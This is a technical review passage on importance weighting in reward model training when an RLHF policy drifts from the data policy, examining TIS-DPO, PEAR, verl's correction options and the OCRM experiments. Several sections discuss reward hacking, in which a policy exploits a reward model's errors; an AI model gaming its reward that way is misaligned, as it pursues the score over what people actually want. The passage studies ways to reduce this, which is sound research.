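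*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) weights individual tokens. DPO scores a response as β times a sum of log-ratios, one per token, so the method can multiply each term by its own weight before the result enters the logistic function. DPO's loss still compares whole responses. By contrast, an ordinary reward model gives each response a single score that doesn't split into per-token terms.

Their weights don't correct for drift between π and μ either. The target is a hypothetical dataset in which every token has the same expected reward, and the weight estimates a token's reward from two contrasting models, one biased towards good responses and one towards bad ones:

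weight = exp(±clamp(log π₊(token) − log π₋(token), −0.5, 1.5)),

with a plus sign in preferred responses and a minus sign in rejected ones. The clamp keeps the weights between 0.61 and 4.5 for preferred tokens and between 0.22 and 1.65 for rejected ones.

On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with LLaMA 2 7B, a safety classifier judged 74.4% of the DPO model's responses safe. TIS-DPO reached 96.7% when the contrasting models came from one DPO run on the original labels and one on the reversed labels, 89.6% when they came from fine-tuning on preferred and rejected responses separately, and 75.9% when they came from prompts alone. Setting every weight to 1 gave 74.9%, and random weights within the limits gave 21%. The choice of token weights clearly matters for this loss, but Liu and colleagues do not report how results vary across seeds, and the best version needs two extra training runs on the same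 preference data. The gain comes from identifying which tokens account for the preference, so it is not evidence that the ratio π/μ of a single token helps a reward model after drift.

### Evidence from supervised fine-tuning

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, compared several levels of weighting in supervised fine-tuning. A model first learns from another model's correct solutions and then goes through reinforcement learning, and they wanted the fine-tuning stage to favor solutions that the learner might write itself. Their method, PEAR, multiplies each token's loss by a ratio of the learner's probabilities to the data policy's, at one of three levels:

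- The sequence version gives every token the full response ratio.
- The token version gives token t the suffix ratio, multiplied by 0.999 for each remaining token.
- The block version gives every token in a block the ratio for everything after that block.

Suffix weights affect the average loss because the fine-tuning data contain only correct solutions. Among these, a suffix weight's average is proportional to the learner's chance of reaching a correct answer if it continued from that token, so the weights emphasize tokens from which the learner can succeed. This proportionality holds for the exact ratios, before discounting and clipping. Over unfiltered responses from μ, the weights would on average change nothing, because a token's loss depends only on that token and the ones before it, and suffix ratios average 1 given those tokens.

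Zhang and colleagues clip each token's log-ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3, and the final log-weight to between −10 and 5. A token that the learner finds less likely can therefore lower the log-weight by at most 0.08, while one it finds more likely can raise it by up to 0.3. In the coin-flip example, these limits would make the average weight grow by 14% per flip until the upper limit of e⁵, about 148, stopped it. The clipped weights are far from unbiased and are best seen as a score of how compatible a solution is with the learner.

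The data were about 100,000 correct responses from Qwen3-8B, and every model then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy across math benchmarks afterwards.

| Fine-tuning loss | Qwen3 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 9% | 23% | 39% | 36% |
| Single-token ratio | 10% | 18% | 38% | 30% |
| Suffix ratio (PEAR) | 12% | 26% | 44% | 41% |

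Single-token ratios did worse than no weights for three of the four models, though each token's weight could only range from 0.92 to 1.35. Zhang and colleagues also compared the three versions of PEAR on logic puzzles. All three did better than unweighted fine-tuning, and the simple sequence version, which uses the full ratio, was highly effective. That result is the most relevant to a reward model, because its loss can use only the full ratio. The clipping matters just as much, however, because it greatly changes the full ratio on long solutions.

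The experiment measured how well a model did after further reinforcement learning, not whether weighting made the fine-tuning loss more accurate for the learner's outputs. A reward model needs to be accurate on π's outputs, so a similar gain is plausible, but this result doesn't establish it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the data policy's probabilities with those of a different Qwen3 model, every version still did substantially better than unweighted fine-tuning, and the best substitute matched the real data policy on single-attempt accuracy. Developers whose preference data come from an unknown model might try the same substitution, though the weights would only approximate importance weights.

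### Evidence from policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, the ratio usually compares two recent versions of the same model. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) multiplies each token's advantage by a single-token ratio and clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies the same kind of clipping to the length-normalized ratio of the whole response. All tokens in a response share one ratio, and differentiating w^(1/T) gives a factor of 1/T, so the update averages the tokens' gradients instead of adding them. GSPO differentiates its ratio with respect to the policy, while importance weights in reward model training are constants. Clipping in PPO and GSPO limits how far one update moves the policy, a purpose it doesn't have in reward modeling.

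The documentation of verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models, describes a wider range of weights. These correct for the mismatch between serving and training programs that Wu and Xu studied, or for responses generated by an older checkpoint. Li (2025) describes the settings in *Rollout Correction*.

| Option | What verl does | Suggested limits |
|---|---|---|
| Token weights | Caps each token's ratio separately | Cap of 1.5 to 5 |
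| Sequence weights | Multiplies the ratios, caps the product and applies it to every token | Cap of 2 to 10 |
| Geometric-mean filter | Drops responses whose length-normalized ratio is out of range, without weighting the others | 0.999 to 1.001 |

The default cap is 2. Before capping, verl limits the log-ratio to between −20 and 20 to prevent overflow. It can then divide the capped weights by their batch mean, but this option is off by default. If the mean is below 1, the division can push weights back above the cap. Li recommends token weights for mild mismatch, sequence weights for severe mismatch, and the filter for long responses. One page lists capped sequence weights as unbiased, which is true only of the uncapped ratio.

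Li justifies the filter with what he calls the length trap. If a typical token ratio is 1.1, the full ratio is 2.6 for a 10-token response and about 13,780 for a 100-token one, so a fixed upper limit on the full ratio rejects the long response. The example is somewhat misleading for data from μ, where log-ratios average below zero and most long responses have very small weights, but a fixed lower limit would reject those responses too. In the lognormal model, at 0.05 nats per token, limits of 0.5 and 2 on the full ratio keep about 30% of 20-token responses and 1% of 200-token ones.

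The documentation claims that developers validated its presets with tens of thousands of GPU hours, but it gives no results comparing token and sequence weights. Its advice about which to use is therefore based only on the bias and variance argument.

Of these options, capped sequence weights and the limit on the log-ratio before exponentiation come closest to what a reward model needs. The filter would be harmful because it keeps responses that are about equally likely under both policies and discards the rest, including those that have become more likely under π. At 0.05 nats of drift per token, only about 0.3% of 200-token responses would fall within the suggested range. Discarding the others can stabilize a policy update, but a reward model has to learn from the responses that are more likely under the new policy.

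## When weighting changes the trained reward model

Clipping, tempering and similar methods approximate the exact importance weights, so they are useful only if exact weights would produce a better reward model. With plenty of data, exact weights help if the network cannot reproduce people's preferences everywhere; otherwise they add noise. The weights can also have almost no effect if the network fits every training pair perfectly.

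### When the unweighted fit is already right

The case for training without weights has three premises:

1. People judge a pair in the same way whichever policy wrote it.
2. Some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces their preferences on every pair that either policy might write.
3. The dataset is large, and training finds the parameters with the lowest loss.

Suppose people prefer response a₁ to a₀ with probability p, and let m be the reward model's score for a₁ minus its score for a₀. Averaged over many labels, the Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is

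−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m),

which is lowest when σ(m) = p. Multiplying the expression by a positive weight doesn't move its minimum. By the second premise, one setting of the parameters reaches the minimum for every pair at once, so it also minimizes the total loss under any positive weights. The weighted and unweighted fits therefore converge to the same scores, apart from a constant for each prompt.

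The third premise often fails where π has shifted to responses that μ rarely generated. Weighting can't make up for the shortage of labels there because it doesn't add any.

The second premise is the disputed one. Ackermann and colleagues assume it is false and use this to explain overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during reinforcement learning while the quality that people perceive stalls or falls. They also derive an upper bound on how much worse the unweighted model can be, and note that this bound does not shrink to zero with more data. But the gap itself does shrink to zero if the second premise holds, so their argument depends on misspecification.

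Some misspecification is likely. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so no network, however large, can fit the preferences of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pooling labels from annotators with different tastes can also produce preferences that no single set of scores reproduces. In the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, reward models had to imitate a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters, which a smaller network may not be able to copy exactly. None of this shows that the misspecification is large enough for weighting to matter.

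### A straight line fitted to a curved reward

Suppose that responses to a prompt have a level of detail of 0, 1 or 2, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0 respectively. People then prefer level 1 to either of the others 73% of the time and are indifferent between levels 0 and 2. The data policy produces levels 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, and the target policy produces them with probabilities 10%, 30% and 60%. The weight is 1/6 for pairs comparing levels 0 and 1, 6 for levels 1 and 2, and 1 for levels 0 and 2.

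A reward model with the single parameter θ scores a response as θ times its level, so it can only reward or penalize detail at a constant rate. On pairs from μ, the loss is lowest at θ = 0.31, because comparisons of levels 0 and 1 are six times as common as comparisons of levels 1 and 2. On pairs from π the proportions are reversed, and the best θ is −0.31. Training on μ's pairs with exact weights also gives θ = −0.31. The unweighted model wrongly ranks every pair of levels 1 and 2, which make up two thirds of π's pairs with two different levels. Reinforcement learning on the unweighted model would keep adding detail after people had stopped wanting it.

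A second reward model has a separate score for each level, so it can represent the true rewards, and with enough data it learns them under any positive weights. The table compares the two models. The true margin between levels 1 and 2 is 1, and the standard errors are large-sample approximations for 1,000 pairs from μ.

| Weights | Straight line: fitted θ with unlimited data | Separate scores: standard error of the margin between levels 1 and 2 |
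|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Tempered, η = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Clipped at 2 | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| Exact | −0.31 | 0.26 |

For the straight line, clipping and tempering leave a bias that more data would not remove. For the model with separate scores, every row is right on average in a large dataset, but exact weights more than double the variance of the margin (a standard error of 0.26 instead of 0.17). The weighted fit relies mostly on the 60 or so pairs that compare levels 1 and 2 directly, while the unweighted fit also uses indirect evidence from comparisons with level 0.

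The labels in this example are noisy, so no reward model can rank every pair the way the annotator did. The weights still don't affect the model with separate scores, because a pair's weight is the same whichever response won. Weights matter only when the network has to fit one pair worse to fit another better.

### Networks that fit every training pair

Even a misspecified reward model may be able to fit every training pair without trading one off against another. This is possible when the preference dataset is separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters gives the preferred response the higher score in every pair. A large network can often reach such a setting after enough epochs, even when some labels are wrong, because a dataset seldom contains the same pair twice with opposite labels.

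The Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum on separable data, since doubling every score lowers it further. Training therefore keeps enlarging the margins. Once a pair has a large margin m, the size of its gradient with respect to the margin is about

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

Weighting a pair by w has the same effect as subtracting log w from its margin. A weight of 8 lowers the margin by 2.1 points, which is large when margins are around 1 and small when they are around 20.

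Suppose a reward model can adjust the margins of two pairs independently, the pairs have weights 1 and 8, and both margins start at zero. Under gradient descent with small steps, the margin m of a pair with weight w satisfies m + e^m = 1 + wt, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate.

| Training time t | Margin, weight 1 | Margin, weight 8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 7.3 |
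| 1 | 0.44 | 1.95 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 4.34 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 8.99 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 15.9 | 1.15 |

At first the margins are nearly proportional to the weights. Later both margins keep growing while the gap between them settles at log 8, about 2.1, so their ratio approaches 1.

Importance weights also had less effect as training continued in an experiment with classifiers. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, the share of test images classified as dogs depended strongly on the weights, but by the end there was no clear relationship. For each of 17 weightings, they also combined networks trained with nine random seeds by majority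 vote. On average, 82% of these 17 classifiers agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks with the same weights and different seeds. Changing the weights therefore altered the predictions no more than changing the seed.

Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the effect of weighting, because the network still fitted all of them. Removing images from one class changed the predictions, but reducing that class's weight did not. This suggests that trimming, which removes pairs altogether, can have an effect that lasts however long training continues. Clipping leaves every weight positive, so its effect may fade.

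Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this result. For a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given size of the parameters. Any weights between 1/M and M lead to the same solution. Weights affect only the speed, and the distance from the solution is at most proportional to

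(log n + KL(p*‖w) + M) / log t,

where t is the number of steps, w stands for the weights scaled to sum to 1, and p* describes how much each example contributes to the maximum-margin solution. They prove a similar result for neural networks with very weak regularization. When the data are not separable, the weights do determine the solution on the part that the classifier cannot separate.

Training on preference pairs may take a very long time to reach the limit. Byrd and Lipton's most extreme weighting shifts margins by log 256, or 5.5 points. At a drift of 5 nats per response, the middle 98% of log-weights in the lognormal model run from about −20 to 0.4. Pairs at the top of this range would need margins about 20 points larger than pairs at the bottom before the two groups had similar gradients. With M = e²⁰, Xu and colleagues' bound is also far too loose to be useful for any practical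 t. Tempering with η = 0.25 narrows the range to about 5 points, close to that of Byrd and Lipton's experiment.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error on the target distribution. Their bound includes the square root of the second moment of the exact importance weights, about 22,000 at 5 nats of drift. This factor stays in the bound whichever weights the developer uses in training.

### Changing the loss

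Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights lose their effect because of the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin m grows, so a weight w acts as a fixed shift in the margin. They replaced the tail of the loss with one that falls like 1/m^α. Gradient descent on separable data then approaches a solution that minimizes the sum of w/m^α for parameters of a fixed size, and that solution depends on the weights however long training lasts.

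With α = 1, if the classifier can adjust the margins independently, a pair's margin ends up proportional to the cube root of its weight, so a weight of 8 permanently doubles the margin. The cube root makes the exact importance weights too weak, so they need to be raised to a power above 1, whereas tempering uses a power below 1. Wang and colleagues study a setting where one class has τ times as many training examples as the other but the two are equally common at test time. They prove that weights of about τ³ make the test error vanish in large problems, provided the classes are far enough apart, while the maximum-margin classifier can have an error of at least 1/8.

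The experiments tested the new loss on two image datasets, with ten random seeds per setting, and continued training after the models reached 100% training accuracy. One dataset had ten cat images for every dog image, and the other contained face photographs, with 33 images in its smallest group. Weighting had little effect with the standard loss but improved accuracy with the new loss, which was up to 9% more accurate than the weighted standard loss. Raising the weights to the power 1.5 or 2 further improved accuracy with the new loss and barely changed it with the standard loss.

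This remedy fits classifiers better than reward models. A classifier's prediction depends only on the sign of its output, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the size of the reward. With the Bradley-Terry loss, a margin of 2 means that people are predicted to prefer the first response 88% of the time, but the margin loses that meaning under a loss with a different tail.

### Early stopping and regularization

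Early stopping is the simplest way to keep the weights effective, and developers often stop reward model training after one or a few epochs anyway. In their experiment closest to reward modeling, Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. BERT usually needs three or four epochs of fine-tuning, and at that point the weights still had a large effect. Models trained with the most extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to converge to similar predictions.

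Noisy labels indirectly help weighting change the trained reward model. Networks usually take longer to memorize wrong labels than to learn general patterns, so a reward model that stops training after one epoch is unlikely to fit all its labels. Flipping 5% of the labels did not help in Byrd and Lipton's experiment because training continued until the network had memorized the flipped labels.

L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, also preserves part of the effect because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Suppose training adds a penalty of λm²/2 for each margin m in the two-pair example. The pair with weight 8 then has 1.9 times the margin of the other pair when λ = 0.1, and 1.5 times when λ = 0.01. The influence of the weights therefore depends on a setting that has nothing to do with the difference between μ and π. Byrd and Lipton objected to regularization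 for this reason and asked how a developer should choose its strength. They found that batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals, also preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

The same objection applies to early stopping. In the table of margins, the weight of 8 produces a ratio of 4.4 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 10, so training time changes the effective weight much as tempering does. A developer who doubles the number of epochs may also weaken the correction. Xu and colleagues add that restoring the influence of the weights need not improve accuracy on new data, because regularization and early stopping also change the margins.

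Wang and colleagues found early stopping useful for both losses. On the face photographs, the standard loss with early stopping was about as good as theirs. On the cat and dog images, their loss was still significantly better.

### Weights that change during training

Dynamic importance weighting, which recomputes the weights for every mini-batch, has often improved deep networks. Fang and colleagues designed it in 2020 to address a circular problem. Estimating weights for complex data requires good features, the features come from a trained classifier, and training the classifier requires the weights. Their method alternates between estimating the weights and training the classifier, and its simplest version compares training and validation examples only by their losses. Reward modeling doesn't have this problem when both language models are available.

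The method's largest gains came on data with wrong labels. When 40% of the labels in a ten-class image dataset were flipped at random, it reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 44.3% for weights estimated from the raw images. The first premise fails here because the training labels follow a different rule from the test labels. The method learned to give mislabeled images small weights, which largely removed them from the training data. The ratio of two language models' response probabilities can't do this, because it doesn't depend on the label.

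A second experiment changed only how common each class was, which is more like a change of policy. In a dataset of clothing images, eight classes had 100 or 200 times as many training images as the other two, and all classes were equally common at test time. The table gives the mean accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Weights | 100 times as many | 200 times as many |
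|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% (1.3) | 79.1% (1.2) |
| Exact | 83.3% (1.1) | 80.2% (2.1) |
| Dynamic | 84.0% (1.8) | 81.4% (1.0) |

At the smaller imbalance, the exact weights were about 0.8 for the common classes and 80 for the rare ones, but had no measurable benefit. At the larger imbalance, the improvement was about one percentage point, within the spread between runs. This small effect agrees with Byrd and Lipton's findings.

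The 2026 successor from Fang and colleagues adjusts earlier weights instead of solving for them exactly, because the next update of the network would make an exact solution out of date. It can also use several measures of the distance between the training and validation data. The paper proves that training converges to a stationary point of the weighted objective, where the gradient is zero. The proof does not cover whether the weights still influence a network that fits all its training data.

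### When the bias of clipping and tempering is nearly free

In the approximation A(η) + B(η)/n for the excess loss, the bias term A is zero at every exponent if the reward model can represent people's preferences. Clipping and tempering then add no bias, and they help only by removing some of the noise that the weights added. Leaving the weights out avoids all of that noise and saves the developer from computing them. A larger reward model comes closer to this case if its extra flexibility reduces A.

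If the reward model is clearly misspecified, as in the straight-line example, the bias matters at every dataset size. Tempering with η = 0.5 moved θ only halfway from the unweighted value to the correct one, and the result would be the same with millions of pairs.

Separable data differ from both cases because training has no fixed endpoint for the weights to shift. With early stopping, the weights mainly determine which pairs the reward model fits first and most tightly. This can help if the heavily weighted pairs have reliable labels, since the model's limited training then focuses on responses like π's. However, the model also memorizes a mislabeled pair much sooner when its weight is large. Capping the weights limits this harm but also slows learning from correctly labeled pairs with large weights. Longer training can make up for most of that slowdown when the model can fit every pair.

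## Sensitivity to the weight settings in off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann and colleagues tested weighted reward model training on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the resulting policies clearly improved. However, their exponent of η = 0.001 makes nearly all the weights equal, so the improvement may come from other parts of their method.

### Alternating between reinforcement learning and retraining

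The method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), starts like ordinary RLHF, in that the developer first trains a reward model on labeled pairs from the fine-tuned model μ. The policy then goes through several stages of reinforcement learning with PPO, each lasting 100,000 generated responses. Between stages, OCRM makes four changes:

- It computes a new weight for every original pair from the current policy's probabilities and μ's.
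- It retrains the reward model on the same pairs and labels with the new weights.
- It changes the reference of the KL penalty. In ordinary RLHF this penalty keeps the policy close to μ, but in OCRM it keeps the policy close to its own version at the start of the stage.
- It resets PPO's optimizer and value function, a network that predicts the expected reward and that PPO uses to compute advantages.

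The number of stages is m, so m = 1 is ordinary PPO for 100,000 responses. In theory the reward model needs retraining after every policy update, because every update changes π. That would take far too much compute, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain only between stages. They move the KL reference because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near the current policy.

### Raw weights in the toy task

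In the toy problem with points in the plane, Ackermann and colleagues used the raw importance weights and retrained the four-unit reward model for 50 epochs after every 200,000 samples. Ordinary PPO stagnated, while the policy trained with OCRM came close to the optimum after three rounds.

Raw weights are workable here because a "response" has only two coordinates. The initial policy is a normal distribution centered on the origin with variance 0.7 in each direction. If reinforcement learning moves its center by 0.7 and cuts the variance to 0.1, the drift is 1.4 nats per response, and ESS/n for pairs is about 3%, ignoring the edges of the allowed square. That is a large loss of data, but more pairs can make up for it because the simulation takes little compute.

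The reward model in the toy task is also certain to be misspecified, since four hidden units cannot reproduce a surface with many bumps. The task shows that exact weights help when the reward model is too simple and the drift is small, but neither condition clearly holds in the language-model experiments.

### The language-model experiments

Ackermann and colleagues used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and answering short chatbot requests from AlpacaFarm with at most 106 tokens. They fine-tuned each language model for one epoch and sampled 278,496 pairs from it at temperature 1.0, which leaves its probabilities unmodified.

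The gold reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 labeled the pairs. It always marked the response with the higher score as preferred, instead of sampling the preference with the Bradley-Terry probability. The labels therefore have no noise or cycles, both of which can make human preferences hard to fit. This also makes it easier for a large network to fit every pair, and if it does, the weights have much less influence.

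During PPO, the policy π sampled responses at temperature 0.7. An exact weight would use π's probabilities at that temperature, because the reward model has to score responses sampled that way. With η = 0.001, the choice of temperature hardly affects the weights.

The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained policy won against the dataset's reference responses, as judged by the gold reward model.

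| Task and policy | PPO | OCRM, m = 2 | OCRM, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The row for Pythia 6.9B uses GRPO, a related algorithm, in place of PPO, and a reward model of only 1 billion parameters. Only the first row averages several seeds. Its three runs start from separately fine-tuned models with their own preference datasets, and the standard deviations are 2.7, 2.9 and 1.7 points. The gain of 10.7 points at m = 3 is well outside that variation, so OCRM as a whole does improve on PPO in summarization. The gains on the chatbot task are 2 to 4 points in single runs, too small to be sure of. The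 gain of 28 points for Pythia 2.8B partly reflects a weak PPO run, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same model.

OCRM also beat PPO when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as both annotator and judge. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, while OCRM won 62.9% at m = 2 and 70.4% at m = 3. GPT-4.1 nano judges pairs, so its labels don't have to be consistent with any single set of scores.

### The sweep over η and α

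Ackermann and colleagues varied the weight settings for Pythia 1B on summarization with m = 2. The gold score is the gold reward model's average score, and higher is better.

| Settings | Win rate | Points above PPO | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.001, α = 0.9 | 74.4% | 10.0 | −6.83 |
| η = 0.001, α = 1 | 74.3% | 9.9 | −6.88 |
| η = 0.003, α = 1 | 70.0% | 5.6 | −7.36 |
| η = 0.01, α = 1 | 74.3% | 9.9 | −6.87 |
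| η = 0.03, α = 1 | 72.2% | 7.8 | −7.12 |
| PPO without retraining | 64.4% | | −7.92 |

"Off-policy corrected reward modeling" concludes that the settings are important but that every tested value beats PPO. The evidence that they are important is weak. The win rate falls, rises and falls again as η increases, which neither a bias nor a variance argument predicts, and each row is a single run. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model with the same settings as the first row (η = 0.001, α = 0.9 and m = 2) won 68.6% in another single run, which is 5.8 points lower. That gap is larger than the 4.4-point range across all the rows, so the differences between rows could be due to variation between runs.

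OCRM's advantage over PPO is steadier, at 5.6 to 10.0 points in the sweep and 9.0 points in the other run. But the PPO baseline had no retraining, change of KL reference or reset, so the sweep shows only that OCRM beats PPO at every tested η, not that any of these weights beats using no weights.

### How much weighting is left

Ackermann and colleagues do not report how much their weights varied, but the lognormal model gives an estimate. The calculations below are not from their paper.

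The estimate assumes a drift of 40 nats per response. This is a reasonable middle value, because in the plots from Ackermann and colleagues the axis for the KL divergence between the policy and μ runs to 60 nats in the main comparison and to 80 in the test of how often to retrain, though the drift at the first retraining is probably smaller than at the end. A drift of 40 nats gives s² = 160 for a pair, so the raw log-weights have a standard deviation of 12.6, and tempering multiplies that by η.

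| η | Standard deviation of the tempered log-weight | Middle 98% of weights, relative to the median | ESS/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.97 to 1.03 | 0.9998 |
| 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.92 to 1.09 | 0.9986 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.75 to 1.34 | 0.98 |
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.41 to 2.4 | 0.87 |

With η = 0.001, nearly every pair has a weight within 3% of the median, and the effective sample size is about 45 pairs below the full 278,496. The weights correct for an intermediate distribution 0.1% of the way from μ to π, or 3% of the way at η = 0.03. If the drift were 80 nats instead of 40, ESS/n would still be 0.9997 at η = 0.001, and 0.75 at η = 0.03.

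The relative weights make even less difference. At 40 nats per response, only about one pair from μ in eight billion has a raw weight above 1, and for weights far below 1, setting α = 0.9 divides the weight by 0.9. After tempering with η = 0.001, this change multiplies every weight by about 1.0001. The first two rows of the sweep are practically the same experiment, so their nearly equal win rates don't show whether α matters at larger η. Ackermann and colleagues found no noticeable difference either and call the combination arguably redundant, because relative weights began as an alternative to flattened ones.

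Real log-weights probably have heavier tails than the lognormal model. For small η this matters less than it does for raw weights, because

ESS/n ≈ 1 − η² × (variance of log w),

whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as η × log w is small for nearly all pairs. If the true variance were four times the model's, ESS/n would be 0.9994 at η = 0.001. At η = 0.03 the approximation is poor, but a lognormal with four times the variance would give 0.56.

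With α = 0.9 and η = 0.001, no tempered weight can exceed 10^0.001, or 1.002, so only very small raw weights can make the tempered weights uneven. A pair needs a raw log-weight of about −693 to lose half its influence. Such pairs would be rare, because two 106-token responses would have to be less likely under π than under μ by an average of 3.3 nats per token. Milder cases are plausible, since reinforcement learning can make a policy so predictable that it almost rules out some of μ's wording. Suppose 10% of the pairs have log-weights 300 nats lower than the rest. At η = 0.001, those pairs keep 74% of the usual weight, and ESS/n is 0.994. At η = 0.03, they keep about 0.01%, which effectively removes them from the dataset, and ESS/n is 0.78.

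Tempering gives more weight to prompts where the policy has changed little, which could also matter at η = 0.03. Under the lognormal model, the average tempered weight of pairs is 3.2 times as large for a prompt where the policy has drifted by 20 nats per response as for one where it has drifted by 40. At η = 0.001 it is only 4% larger.

### The geometric-mean guideline

Ackermann and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for η. They write that, because the chatbot responses have 106 tokens, η = 0.001 with α = 1 approximately gives the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. But the geometric mean requires η = 1/106, or about 0.0094, so their exponent is about nine times too small. Counting the tokens of both responses in a pair gives 1/212, or about 0.0047, which is still almost five times their value.

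The setting in the sweep closest to a true geometric mean is η = 0.01, which had a win rate of 74.3%. Under the lognormal model, η = 1/106 gives an ESS/n of 0.986 at 40 nats of drift. Developers who follow the guideline will use a different exponent from those who copy 0.001, but both will train a reward model on nearly equal weights.

### What the ablations separate

The single-seed ablations for Pythia 1B on summarization test two of OCRM's other changes. One PPO run kept the original reward model and reset only the value function and optimizer. Another kept the original reward model and changed only the KL reference.

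| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| OCRM, m = 2 | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| OCRM, m = 3 | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Changing the KL reference alone gains 7.9 points, while OCRM gains 9.0 at m = 2 and 12.1 at m = 3. The full method therefore adds 1.1 points at m = 2 and 4.2 at m = 3, and the three-seed standard deviation of OCRM at m = 2 is 2.9 points. The ablation table does not give the number of stages for the run with the new reference, so it is unclear which comparison is fairer.

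Moving the reference lets the policy get further from μ, so it might work simply as a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues checked this by running ordinary PPO with penalty strengths from β = 0.05 down to 0.001. Lowering β from the default of 0.05 to 0.03 improved PPO's gold score, but no strength matched OCRM.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a later paper with the same first author. They find that the moving reference, which they call Reference Resets, leads the policy to flatter regions, where a small change in the policy's parameters changes the reward only slightly, and that the reward model is more accurate there.

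Their argument for why flatness matters assumes that the true reward changes gradually, by at most Lδ between two responses a distance δ apart. If the reward model scores such a pair more than K apart, with K larger than Lδ, it must be wrong about the pair. They prove that the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own pairs then exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × (share of the policy's pairs with such a jump).

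A policy in a flat region produces fewer of these pairs, so the loss under π can fall without any change to the reward model. The argument that flat regions lead to fewer jumps assumes continuous responses and a normally distributed policy, and neither assumption holds for text. To address this, the paper reports experiments in which the size of the policy's gradient correlates with the reward model's accuracy.

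If this explanation is right, most of OCRM's gain in the ablation comes from where the policy ends up, not from correcting the reward model. The final win rate would then be a poor measure of the weights, because the policy can improve while the reward model stays the same.

### The missing control

OCRM at m = 2 differs from PPO with the new KL reference in that it retrains the reward model, weights the pairs while retraining, and resets the value function and optimizer. None of the controls retrains the reward model with η = 0, which would remove only the weights. The remaining 1 to 4 points could therefore come from the weights, retraining, combining the reset with the new reference, or chance.

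Retraining the reward model could help even without importance weights. PPO finds responses that the current reward model scores too highly, and a second model trained on the same pairs in a different order may not make the same mistakes. Evidence from ensembles supports this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Coste and colleagues, who found that optimizing against several reward models at once reduces reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of a reward model's errors. It also cites Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that policies still exploit errors that all the models share. OCRM's successive reward models probably share many errors, since they learn from the same labels.

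The weights at η = 0.001 are nearly equal but could still have a small effect. Weighting shifts the average gradient over the dataset by the product of the correlation between weights and gradients, the standard deviation of the weights and the standard deviation of the gradients. Under the lognormal model, with 278,496 pairs and η = 0.001, this shift equals the sampling error of the average gradient when the correlation is 0.15. The weights could then change the reward model about as much as collecting a new dataset of the same size would, though in a consistent direction. At η = 0.03, a correlation of 0.005 would be enough, so a comparison with η = 0 would be much more informative there.

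If the control matched OCRM, this would show that the weights contribute nothing at η = 0.001, but stronger weights could still help. The sweep stops at 0.03, and even η = 0.1 would leave an ESS/n of about 20%, or some 56,000 pairs, at 40 nats of drift. If the control did clearly worse over several seeds, even very slight weighting would matter, and the lognormal estimate would probably be missing something about the real weights.

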